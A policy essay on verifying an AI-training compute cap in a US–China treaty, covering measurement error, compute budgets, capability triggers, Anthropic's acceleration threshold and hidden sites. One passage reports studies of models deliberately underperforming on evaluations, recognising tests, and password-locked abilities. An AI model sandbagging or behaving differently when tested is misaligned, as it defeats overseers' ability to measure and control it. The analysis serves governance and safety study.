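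*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests further measures for small clusters: lowering the size at which clusters need monitoring, enlisting internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. It concedes that a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and that a competent adversary might get past the internet providers. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few private individuals own that many. They mention eight as a possible lower limit.

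According to Ansari, a scholar named Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all such infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The objection is less persuasive while advanced training depends on scarce chips from a handful of factories, but it would become stronger if ordinary computers became good enough for such training.

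### Small excesses that add up

At declared sites, a state might use slightly more computing for training each month than it admits, always staying within the inspectors' measurement error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a bomb in small portions, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which it takes the same amount at once. Enough for a bomb means 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235. A plant that handles nuclear material in bulk can never account for every gram, and a state can hide what it takes in that discrepancy. The agency therefore sets two goals for each plant, one for the total missing over an accounting period and another for detecting a sudden removal in time.

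A tolerance band for single readings, such as the one in the test ban, deals with abrupt breaches. To detect protracted ones, inspectors can add up the discrepancies between measured and declared computing. Suppose they compare the two every month, with a random error of standard deviation σ, and the state hides an excess of 0.5σ each time. If the inspectors react only to readings at least 3σ too high, that excess is far too small to stand out in any one month.

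After n months, the hidden excess has grown to 0.5nσ. Random errors partly cancel, so if they are independent the standard deviation of their sum grows only to √n × σ. The ratio between the two is

0.5nσ / (√n × σ) = 0.5√n,

which reaches 3 when n = 36.

| Months | Hidden excess | Random error in the sum | Ratio | Ratio with a constant error as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
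| 9 | 4.5σ | 3σ | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 18σ | 6σ | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50σ | 10σ | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Even at 36 months, a check at three standard deviations has only an even chance of catching the state, because random variation can push the sum up or down. Factory engineers use a quicker version to detect when a machine has drifted. Inspectors using it would subtract a small allowance from the running total each month, say 0.25σ, never let the total fall below zero, and raise the alarm when it reached 8σ. By a standard approximation, this would detect the cheating state after about 29 months on average and falsely flag an honest one about once in 60 years.

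That may still be too late. Say a site performs 10^24 FLOP a month and inspectors can measure this to within 10%, so σ is 10^23 FLOP. The hidden excess is then 5 × 10^22 FLOP a month, which adds up to the cap of 10^24 FLOP after 20 months. The state could have finished training an extra model at the cap nine months before the average alarm. Better meters would help a good deal. If σ were half as large, the same excess would equal one σ each month, and the ratio would reach 3 after nine months.

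The last column of the table adds a constant error in the inspectors' method that they don't know about, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a σ. This error grows in proportion to the hidden excess instead of cancelling out, so the ratio approaches 2 and never reaches 3, however long the inspectors wait. If they ignore this error and trust the sum, more data makes them more confident in a wrong answer. They will eventually convict an honest state if their meter reads half a σ too high, and will never detect this cheating if it reads half a σ too low.

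A wrong guess at how fully a site uses its chips is an error of this kind. Inspectors could reduce it by running a job of known size on the site's own chips, the equivalent of a calibration explosion at a nuclear test site. They could also watch for changes in the readings and ignore their level. That would catch a state that began to cheat in the third year, but not one that had cheated from the first day, because the inspectors would take its excess for normal.

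### A budget for a whole country

A treaty could avoid the question of which runs belong together by limiting the total compute a state uses for training each year. The closest existing proposal is Heim and colleagues' compute budget for a cloud customer. If the budget applied to a country, splitting a run would not gain the country any extra compute, because the run would use up the same amount of the allowance whether one firm did it in one piece or eight firms did it in forty. The budget would also count the compute a state uses to train twenty versions of a model and keep the best, or to build a separate specialist model for each task.

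The budget would need to cover a rolling period, because under a calendar-year budget a run that began in December could draw on two years' allowances. Each run would also need its own cap, or a state could use its whole budget on one enormous model. The Washington Naval Treaty limited both the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and the size of each ship.

The hard part is choosing the size of a country's annual compute budget. If the budget equalled the cap on a single run, 10^24 FLOP, the whole country could train one model of that size a year and nothing else. If its hospitals, carmakers, universities and software firms instead needed a hundred runs of 10^23 FLOP between them, the budget would have to be 10^25 FLOP. A government willing to cancel those projects could then put the whole budget into a single secret run at ten times the cap. A budget large enough for civilian needs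 therefore cannot prevent a breach by itself, although it does limit how large the breach can be.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from other uses of chips. A country with a million H100s, working at 40% of their rated speed, performs about 1.25 × 10^28 operations a year. If inspectors mistook 1% of that computing for ordinary use when it was training, they would miss about twelve times a training budget of 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues propose connecting chips with slow cables so that they can run finished models but can't easily train new ones. Advances that let training work over slower connections would make this less effective.

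Counting all computing would remove the need to separate training from other uses, but the limit would then apply to every hospital and business that merely uses a model. Scher and colleagues come close to this in one article, which would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Chips are much easier to count than operations. Scher and colleagues intend the limit to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth, but it would constrain a country whose use of AI was growing quickly long before that country trained anything dangerous.

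Each country would have to share out its training budget. A government could auction it, which would favour the richest companies, or allocate it, which would favour those with the best connections. A university group that wanted to train a small model to read X-rays would need a share of the budget. The draft treaty lets its technical body make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and drafters could also exclude such uses from the budget. Inspectors would then have to check that a run declared as medical really was, and the people best placed to tell them would work for the state that had declared it.

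## Can a test of capability replace a limit on compute?

Caps, budgets and running totals all count operations, but a rival fears a finished model that can do something dangerous. A treaty could address that fear directly with a capability trigger, a rule that applies when a model can do a specified dangerous thing, or when someone expects that it will be able to.

The argument for switching to a capability test is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, however much compute was used to train it, and that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. If both premises hold, a compute cap forbids some harmless models and permits a growing number of dangerous ones, so the rule should limit capability instead. The premises are fairly safe, but the switch also requires inspectors who can measure capability in time to act on it, inside a state that would prefer them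 to find nothing, and that is much harder to assume.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is a 2024 essay by Sara Hooker, who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adapts her argument for policymakers. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and new designs raise a model's ability without a matching rise in compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

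Cohere's more recent examples compare models by size. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have banned Falcon but allowed Llama, the better model.

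Still, comparing models by parameter count makes compute look like a worse guide to ability than it is. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times the compute. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that Cohere also cites as a large model outperformed by a small one, used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B. When a small model outperforms a larger one because it trained for long enough to use more compute, compute still tracks ability.

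Hooker also argued that risk differs from ability because it depends on the training data, where people use the model and how much safety work its developer did. This objection applies to capability triggers as much as to compute thresholds. Cohere suggested adding other measures, letting thresholds change over time and defining clearly how to count FLOP. It didn't ask policymakers to replace compute thresholds with capability triggers.

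One of Cohere's objections in July 2024 was that it expected no existing model to meet the thresholds in force, but within a year dozens had met the EU's. Hooker's main objection has held up much better. Heim and Koessler replied in 2024 that her paper lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. A year later, Erben, Heim and colleagues accepted that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. They recommend using compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time, and advise against using it to track a specific level of ability. Their advice suits a law that gives extra duties to leading developers, but a treaty cap has to use compute to track a specific level of ability.

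### Designation under the EU AI Act

European law already contains a capability trigger. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex lists what the Commission should consider: the model's parameters, data and compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, its tools and its number of users. A company above 10^25 can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

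The European test is unsuited to a treaty because it compares each model with the best ones available. If a treaty stopped developers from building more capable models, the leading models would keep counting as high-impact even if they were harmless. If better models kept appearing, a dangerous model could drop out of the category a few years after its release without having become any safer.

### Anthropic's line for AI research

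AI companies have written capability thresholds that don't depend on what other developers' models can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, set its highest danger level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is more instructive because the company has declared it met and an outside evaluator has examined the evidence.

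Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two ways to reach the threshold. The company's models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires three things:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
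- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace it would grow 9^2 = 81-fold in a year, and at r times the pace, 9^r-fold. Estimates of r that look close together can therefore imply very different yearly growth.

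| Pace relative to normal (r) | Yearly growth in effective compute (9^r) | Where the figure for r comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17 | A pace that would not have surprised METR |
| 1.9 | 65 | METR's main benchmark estimate, October 2026 |
| 1.97 | 76 | METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report |
| 2 | 81 | Anthropic's threshold |
| 3 | 729 | A pace that would not have surprised METR |

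In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the evaluation group METR found in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

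METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

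METR also assessed the position in October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the line. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

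The result also depends on the baseline pace. If the usual pace was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure falls to 1.7, and if it was 5% lower, the figure rises to 2.0. METR noted that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might make the later rise look bigger than it was. Two honest analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and rival governments would be even more likely to disagree.

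On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

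The policy doesn't then require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically and report on the results. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but says it can't commit to following them alone. Under an earlier version of the policy, the company would stop training at a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. As Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped that pledge in favour of more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

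Meeting this threshold is therefore more like passing a reporting threshold than breaking a ban. Anthropic had little to lose by announcing it, and a company selling shares may face lawsuits over what it leaves out of its prospectus. A state that would have to shut down its best model has no such reasons to admit it. But Anthropic has promised to keep to the stricter measures if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and a verified treaty could in principle provide that confidence.

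### News that arrives late

A capability test requires a trained model, and the result can come much later. If Anthropic crossed its threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce it. In that time, a state with 1,000 H100s could finish several training runs of 10^24 FLOP. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

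A trigger based on expected ability deals with the delay, but only by relying on forecasts made by the party that the rule restrains. Anthropic has not told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators could not discuss the forecasts either. A state would have at least as much reason as Anthropic to hide such forecasts from a rival, and much less reason to conclude from them that it had to stop.

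Anthropic's measure is also slow to respond. In its example, compute triples each year whether or not AI helps, so for effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times its usual pace. Cotra estimates that efficiency gains would have to speed up by about 2 to 3 times. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so she squares that figure and finds that researchers must be working 4 to 9 times faster. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, she arrives at about 10. Her model is rough, but it implies that by the time the overall pace has doubled, AI has already transformed the research behind it. Under a fixed cap on compute, the same trigger would respond earlier, because compute would contribute no growth and efficiency would only have to improve at twice its usual pace, which on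 her assumptions takes about four times the labour.

### Abilities that tests miss

Capability tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores no longer show how much better one is than another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Measuring compute doesn't have this problem, because counting to 10^26 operations is as easy as counting to 10^24.

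A model's ability can also increase after the test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Inspectors who test a bare model in March may learn little about what it can do in September, after its developer has fine-tuned it and connected it to better tools.

A model may also deliberately score below its ability. Apollo Research, a British safety group, tested this in 2024 by giving models multiplication problems along with a document saying that the developers would remove their arithmetic ability if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when a good score was to its advantage and 34% when it wasn't. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 82% to 62%, still above the threshold. The results show that models can underperform on purpose and sometimes do, but not how often they do so unprompted,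 because the experimenters had made the incentive obvious. However, a treaty with a published capability limit would also make the incentive obvious to models.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed several models a mixture of evaluations and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Anthropic now assesses evaluation awareness alongside sabotage and other behaviour, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but it has to recognise the test before it can choose to behave differently.

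Inspectors have some remedies for deliberate underperformance. In a 2024 study, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how evaluators used an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped them judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. They also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. The first method requires the freedom to retrain the model, and the second requires access to its reasoning and truthful answers from its maker. A friendly company may grant an evaluator all of this, but a state that did so would give its rival's inspectors a chance to study, and perhaps copy, its best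 model.

### Choosing what the inspectors see

If a state can choose which model inspectors test, it can hide its capabilities without needing a deceptive model. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on a public leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the same leaderboard before the launch. Meta wanted to look strong, but a state under a capability limit could use the same freedom to pick a version that looks weak.

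Withholding models distorts estimates of progress as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. METR had unusually good access, but it worked from records and interviews and didn't test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

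Repeated attempts make a capability limit easier to evade. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking, and scores vary randomly with a standard error of 3 points. A model whose true score is 52 has about a 25% chance of scoring below 50. If the state may submit slightly altered versions until one does, it has about a 77% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Averaging the five scores would reduce that chance to about 7%, provided the inspectors knew about all five attempts.

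### Do developers hug capability lines?

Anthropic's August report is the closest thing to a documented case of threshold-hugging. The company had a threshold of 2, its indicator was at 1.97, and it said publicly that the figure was below 2. A company hugging the threshold might report this, but so might an honest company whose best estimate happened to fall there, and three months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The record supports METR's complaint about the wording but doesn't establish a motive.

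Another documented move is to change what a developer must do when it reaches the limit. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it openly dropped its commitment to stop and gave its reasons. States would find this harder because changing a treaty requires the other side's consent, but they could push for the same change as their models approached the limit.

Narrow readings of capability tests are so far only a possibility. Anthropic's first test is met only by models that could replace its *entire* research staff at up to five times the cost. Read strictly, it would not cover a model that could do the work of all but ten people, or of everyone at six times the cost. Anthropic has not needed that reading, because it says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its researchers. If a treaty used such a test, lawyers for both sides would look for these gaps from the start.

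The most worrying tactic, leaving an ability undeveloped until it is needed, is also conjecture. But some developers already remove material on dangerous biology from their training data, for good reasons, and a state could do the same for every ability on the treaty's list while keeping the data for later. For example, it might train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP that scores 40 on the hacking test, well within the law, when a further 5 × 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning would raise the score to 60. That extra training would take less than fifteen hours on 1,000 H100s at full rated speed. Iran was in a similar position when it held uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.

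### Compute first, then a test

Heim and Koessler would use both measures, with compute as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention and makes its developer look for risks. Capability tests, which are more precise but slower and harder, should then determine what precautions the model needs. Regulators could impose some precautions on the basis of compute alone and lift them if they proved unnecessary. Tests can't come first, because a model can't be tested before it exists and nobody has the staff to examine every model in the world.

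A treaty might require testing any model once the compute behind it passes 10^23 FLOP, counting every later round of training and the compute used to generate its synthetic data. Inspectors would give the model the hacking test. The state could not use or improve a model that scored 50 or more, and the treaty would impose no other cap.

| Move by the state | Does the filter bring it to a test? | Does the test stop it? |
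|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Only if the model is dangerous; the five percent no longer matters |
| Better methods each year at 9.9 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes, but after training |
| Four legs of 7.5 × 10^23 | Yes, during the first | Yes, but after training |
| Eleven rounds of 10^22 on one new model | Yes, during the last | Yes, if inspectors have added up the rounds |
| A student model of 8 × 10^22, taught by an existing large model | No | No |
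| Much heavier inference on a model that passed | No new training to count | Only if inspectors tested it that way |
| A final round of training after the test | Already tested | Only if the rule requires a new test |
| A model that hides its ability | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A run at a secret site | No | No |

The rule works best against a state that keeps improving its methods while using the same number of FLOP, which is the case a bare compute cap handles worst. It also removes most disputes over small overruns. A leader would find it easier to justify a crisis over a model that can hack into power stations than over a training run that was five percent over the limit.

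However, efficiency gains weaken the filter itself. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will fall below the filter in about two years. A filter at 10^22 would catch that model for about four years, but it would also cover far more models, including some that small unmonitored clusters can train.

A rule that requires a new test whenever the training since the last one adds up to, say, 10% more compute could miss the final round of training. In the hacking example, that round needs only 5 × 10^22 on top of 8 × 10^23, or about 6%. Inspectors would do better to attempt the final step themselves, by fine-tuning the model for the forbidden task and seeing how far it gets. But they would then be creating the dangerous model themselves, on the rival's soil and with the rival watching.

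Even if precautions are imposed first and lifted only after a low score, a state still has an incentive to make its model underperform. This is the main reason to keep a compute cap alongside the test. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a state that fools the inspectors about a declared model can have trained it with no more compute than that. If the test had replaced the cap, a state that could fake one result would be free to train at 10^26 FLOP.

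## Can limits and responses be designed to leave less to gain?

If a treaty keeps a compute cap as a backstop to capability tests, states will still have reasons to train just under it, improve their methods, split their runs and exceed it slightly. Drafters can make these moves easier to see, less rewarding or more expensive. Each approach has a drawback, and some create a new limit that states can stay just under.

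### A monitored band below the cap

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if both American and Chinese inspectors approve it. The treaty's technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that engineers may make during the run. While the model is training, the body can ask for saved copies of it and can order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Afterwards, the body can test the finished model without giving the rival state access to it.

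This band is aimed mainly at efficiency gains. If a state trains at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP every year, inspectors get a series of models trained with the same amount of compute. If the later models perform better, the difference measures how much the state's methods have improved, and the technical body can use it to argue for a lower cap. The comparison is more useful alongside the list of approved techniques. If the body has approved nothing new, test scores should hardly change, so a clear rise would suggest that someone is using unapproved methods. The comparison would be unreliable if a model hid its ability or the state kept its best methods out of declared runs.

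Some threshold-hugging would probably move down to 10^22 FLOP, because runs below that level need neither permission nor approved techniques. A state would not build its strongest model there, because the cap allows a hundred times as much compute. If methods improve threefold a year, then in just over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP will match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of yearly gains from 3-fold to 60-fold, and at 60-fold this would take little more than a year.

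A state can run experiments at 10^22 FLOP. One lawful cluster of sixteen H100s could complete about fifty such runs a year, and ten separate clusters could complete five hundred, all without inspectors. The state could not apply what it learned to declared runs until the technical body approved the new technique. The knowledge would be most valuable to a state that planned to leave the treaty or had a hidden site. The band therefore controls strong models better than it controls the research behind them.

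Most of the burden falls on people whose work worries nobody. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, one of 10^22 costs about $10,000, so a university group with a modest grant could afford a run that needs the consent of two governments. The draft allows a presumption of approval for safe fields such as medical technology. Drafters could also raise the bottom of the band to 10^23 FLOP. That would spare many small projects but let each unsupervised experiment use up to ten times as much compute, although a run of that size would take about ten weeks on sixteen H100s.

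### Who can move the cap?

A cap has to fall to keep up with better methods. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Suppose one state's laboratories find a better way to filter data, using a technique already on the approved list, and it triples training efficiency. The technical body detects this in tests, and its director cuts the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The state with the new method has no reason to extend the cut, and it doesn't need to argue against it, because the old cap returns automatically if the council can't agree. Its rival may not want the cut either, if it expects to copy the method within months. Scher and colleagues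 point out that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. However, the requirement also lets a state block a lasting cut to a cap that has become too loose.

However, either state's inspectors can refuse any single run in the monitored band. If one state blocks the lower cap, the other can refuse every run above 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which imposes the lower cap in practice. The first state can then do the same. The working limit would be whatever the stricter government tolerated at the time, possibly as low as 10^22 FLOP. A state would gain much less by blocking a cut, but each government could also stop the other's lawful training over an unrelated dispute, such as one about tariffs.

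Suspicion would make it even harder to agree on cuts to the cap. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an opinion piece from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A lower cap restricts new models but leaves existing ones in use, so a government with that view could easily see a proposed cut as an attempt to preserve the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

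The treaty could instead schedule cuts that take effect by default. The cap might fall to a third of its level each year unless both states agreed to stop, so either state could keep the cuts going by refusing. The drafters would have to guess the rate of progress in advance, but even a poor guess would help. If methods improved sixfold a year, the effective compute of a run at the cap would be four times the original after two years, compared with 36 times under a fixed cap. If methods improved only 2.1-fold a year, effective compute would fall to about half the original, and states would lose capability that the treaty had meant to allow. Yearly cuts would also encourage a rush of large runs just before each cut. Monthly cuts of about 9% would lower the cap by about the same amount over a year and leave less to gain from rushing.

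The EU has a more flexible procedure. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time. The companies bound by that threshold have no vote on it, whereas the main states bound by a treaty would also decide whether to change its threshold. Drafters could still adopt the EU's default by letting the director's cuts stand unless both states rejected them. But then one official could restrict a leading industry in two superpowers, and a government that had lost confidence in the director could not remove them on its own, because removal also requires consensus.

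### Restricting better methods

A treaty can try to stop people from using or discovering better methods instead of lowering the cap as methods improve. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts use through the approved list and discovery through a separate ban on research. The ban covers research into better ways of training general-purpose models, methods that would allow training outside monitored sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would classify restricted work as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. States would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

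The list is the easier of the two to enforce, because inspectors already see the code and data for every run in the monitored band. A new technique stays forbidden until both states accept it, so here the veto favours restraint. But the list covers only methods that change a model's parameters, so it would not stop better prompting or heavier use of inference.

The research ban could itself invite salami tactics. As worded, it applies to training improvements that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. A 5% improvement fits neither description, but 23 of them in a row would triple efficiency. In their notes, Scher and colleagues call for a broader ban on all research that might make training more efficient. A better rule would measure each new training recipe's total gain over a fixed recipe from the year the treaty began.

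American and Chinese officials would check the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. An intelligence agency might notice if several of them suddenly disappeared from public view. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI, so a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

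The interviews may fail to expose a secret project if the researcher's home government sends someone to observe, supposedly to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewer. Few people would reveal such a project in front of an official from the government running it. *The Closing Window* adds that a state may refuse inspectors access to its classified AI research whether or not it is breaking the rules, so its rival can't tell from a refusal whether it is.

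AI research by AI systems is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the field substantially. By November 2026 Anthropic had declared that its threshold for accelerated research had been met. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about experiments that AI agents had designed and run, so inspectors would have to examine how states used existing models. The draft mostly leaves that use unrestricted. *The Closing Window* accepts that restrictions aimed at human researchers would become far less effective.

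There are also objections of principle to the ban, because it would make it illegal to publish certain mathematical and engineering ideas, and officials from a rival power would question scientists about their work. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

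Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that leaving it unrestricted would be worse for both liberty and safety. If efficiency triples every year, the clusters that inspectors need to watch shrink at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. They also note that progress can come in jumps. On one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

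That reply is strong for a treaty meant to last decades. It is less persuasive for a cap meant to gain a year or two, although *The Closing Window* predicts that anything longer than a few months would need some limits on research. The approved list should come first, because it restricts what people do with large amounts of compute and leaves them free to think and publish. A wider ban would rest on a guess about its benefits. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much such bans would slow the fall in the compute that a dangerous model requires.

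### How low can the cap go?

Lowering the cap helps only while inspectors can enforce the lower number. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a measure stops working. As the cap falls, they expect searches for secret sites to stop working before chip controls do.

Part of the reason is that a large computing site gives off heat and needs unusual cooling equipment, while a small one can pass for an ordinary building. The times in this table assume that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

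| Hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for the size of building | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 293 days | 29 days |

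Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an analysis in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single study with a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

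Cutting the draft's cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would limit declared sites to a tenth of the compute they could use before, but a hidden site could still do everything it did before. Each cut that inspectors can't enforce everywhere makes cheating more advantageous and mainly restrains the state that complies.

Better control of chips would help more than another cut to the compute limit. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. If the treaty tracked every new chip, this hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out. But if it halved every two years while efficiency tripled every year, the surviving chips' effective training capacity would still roughly double each year.

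Even where inspectors can detect a breach, they may have too little time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Neither advances its AI, but both keep installing chips, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need fewer than six, even though neither country had broken a rule.

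A shorter warning time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The payoffs are assumed, so these dates are not forecasts. The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter, and it suggests that a treaty that limits training but lets chips accumulate will give each side less and less warning. The draft's power to limit annual chip production would slow that process, but would leave everyone who uses AI somewhat worse off.

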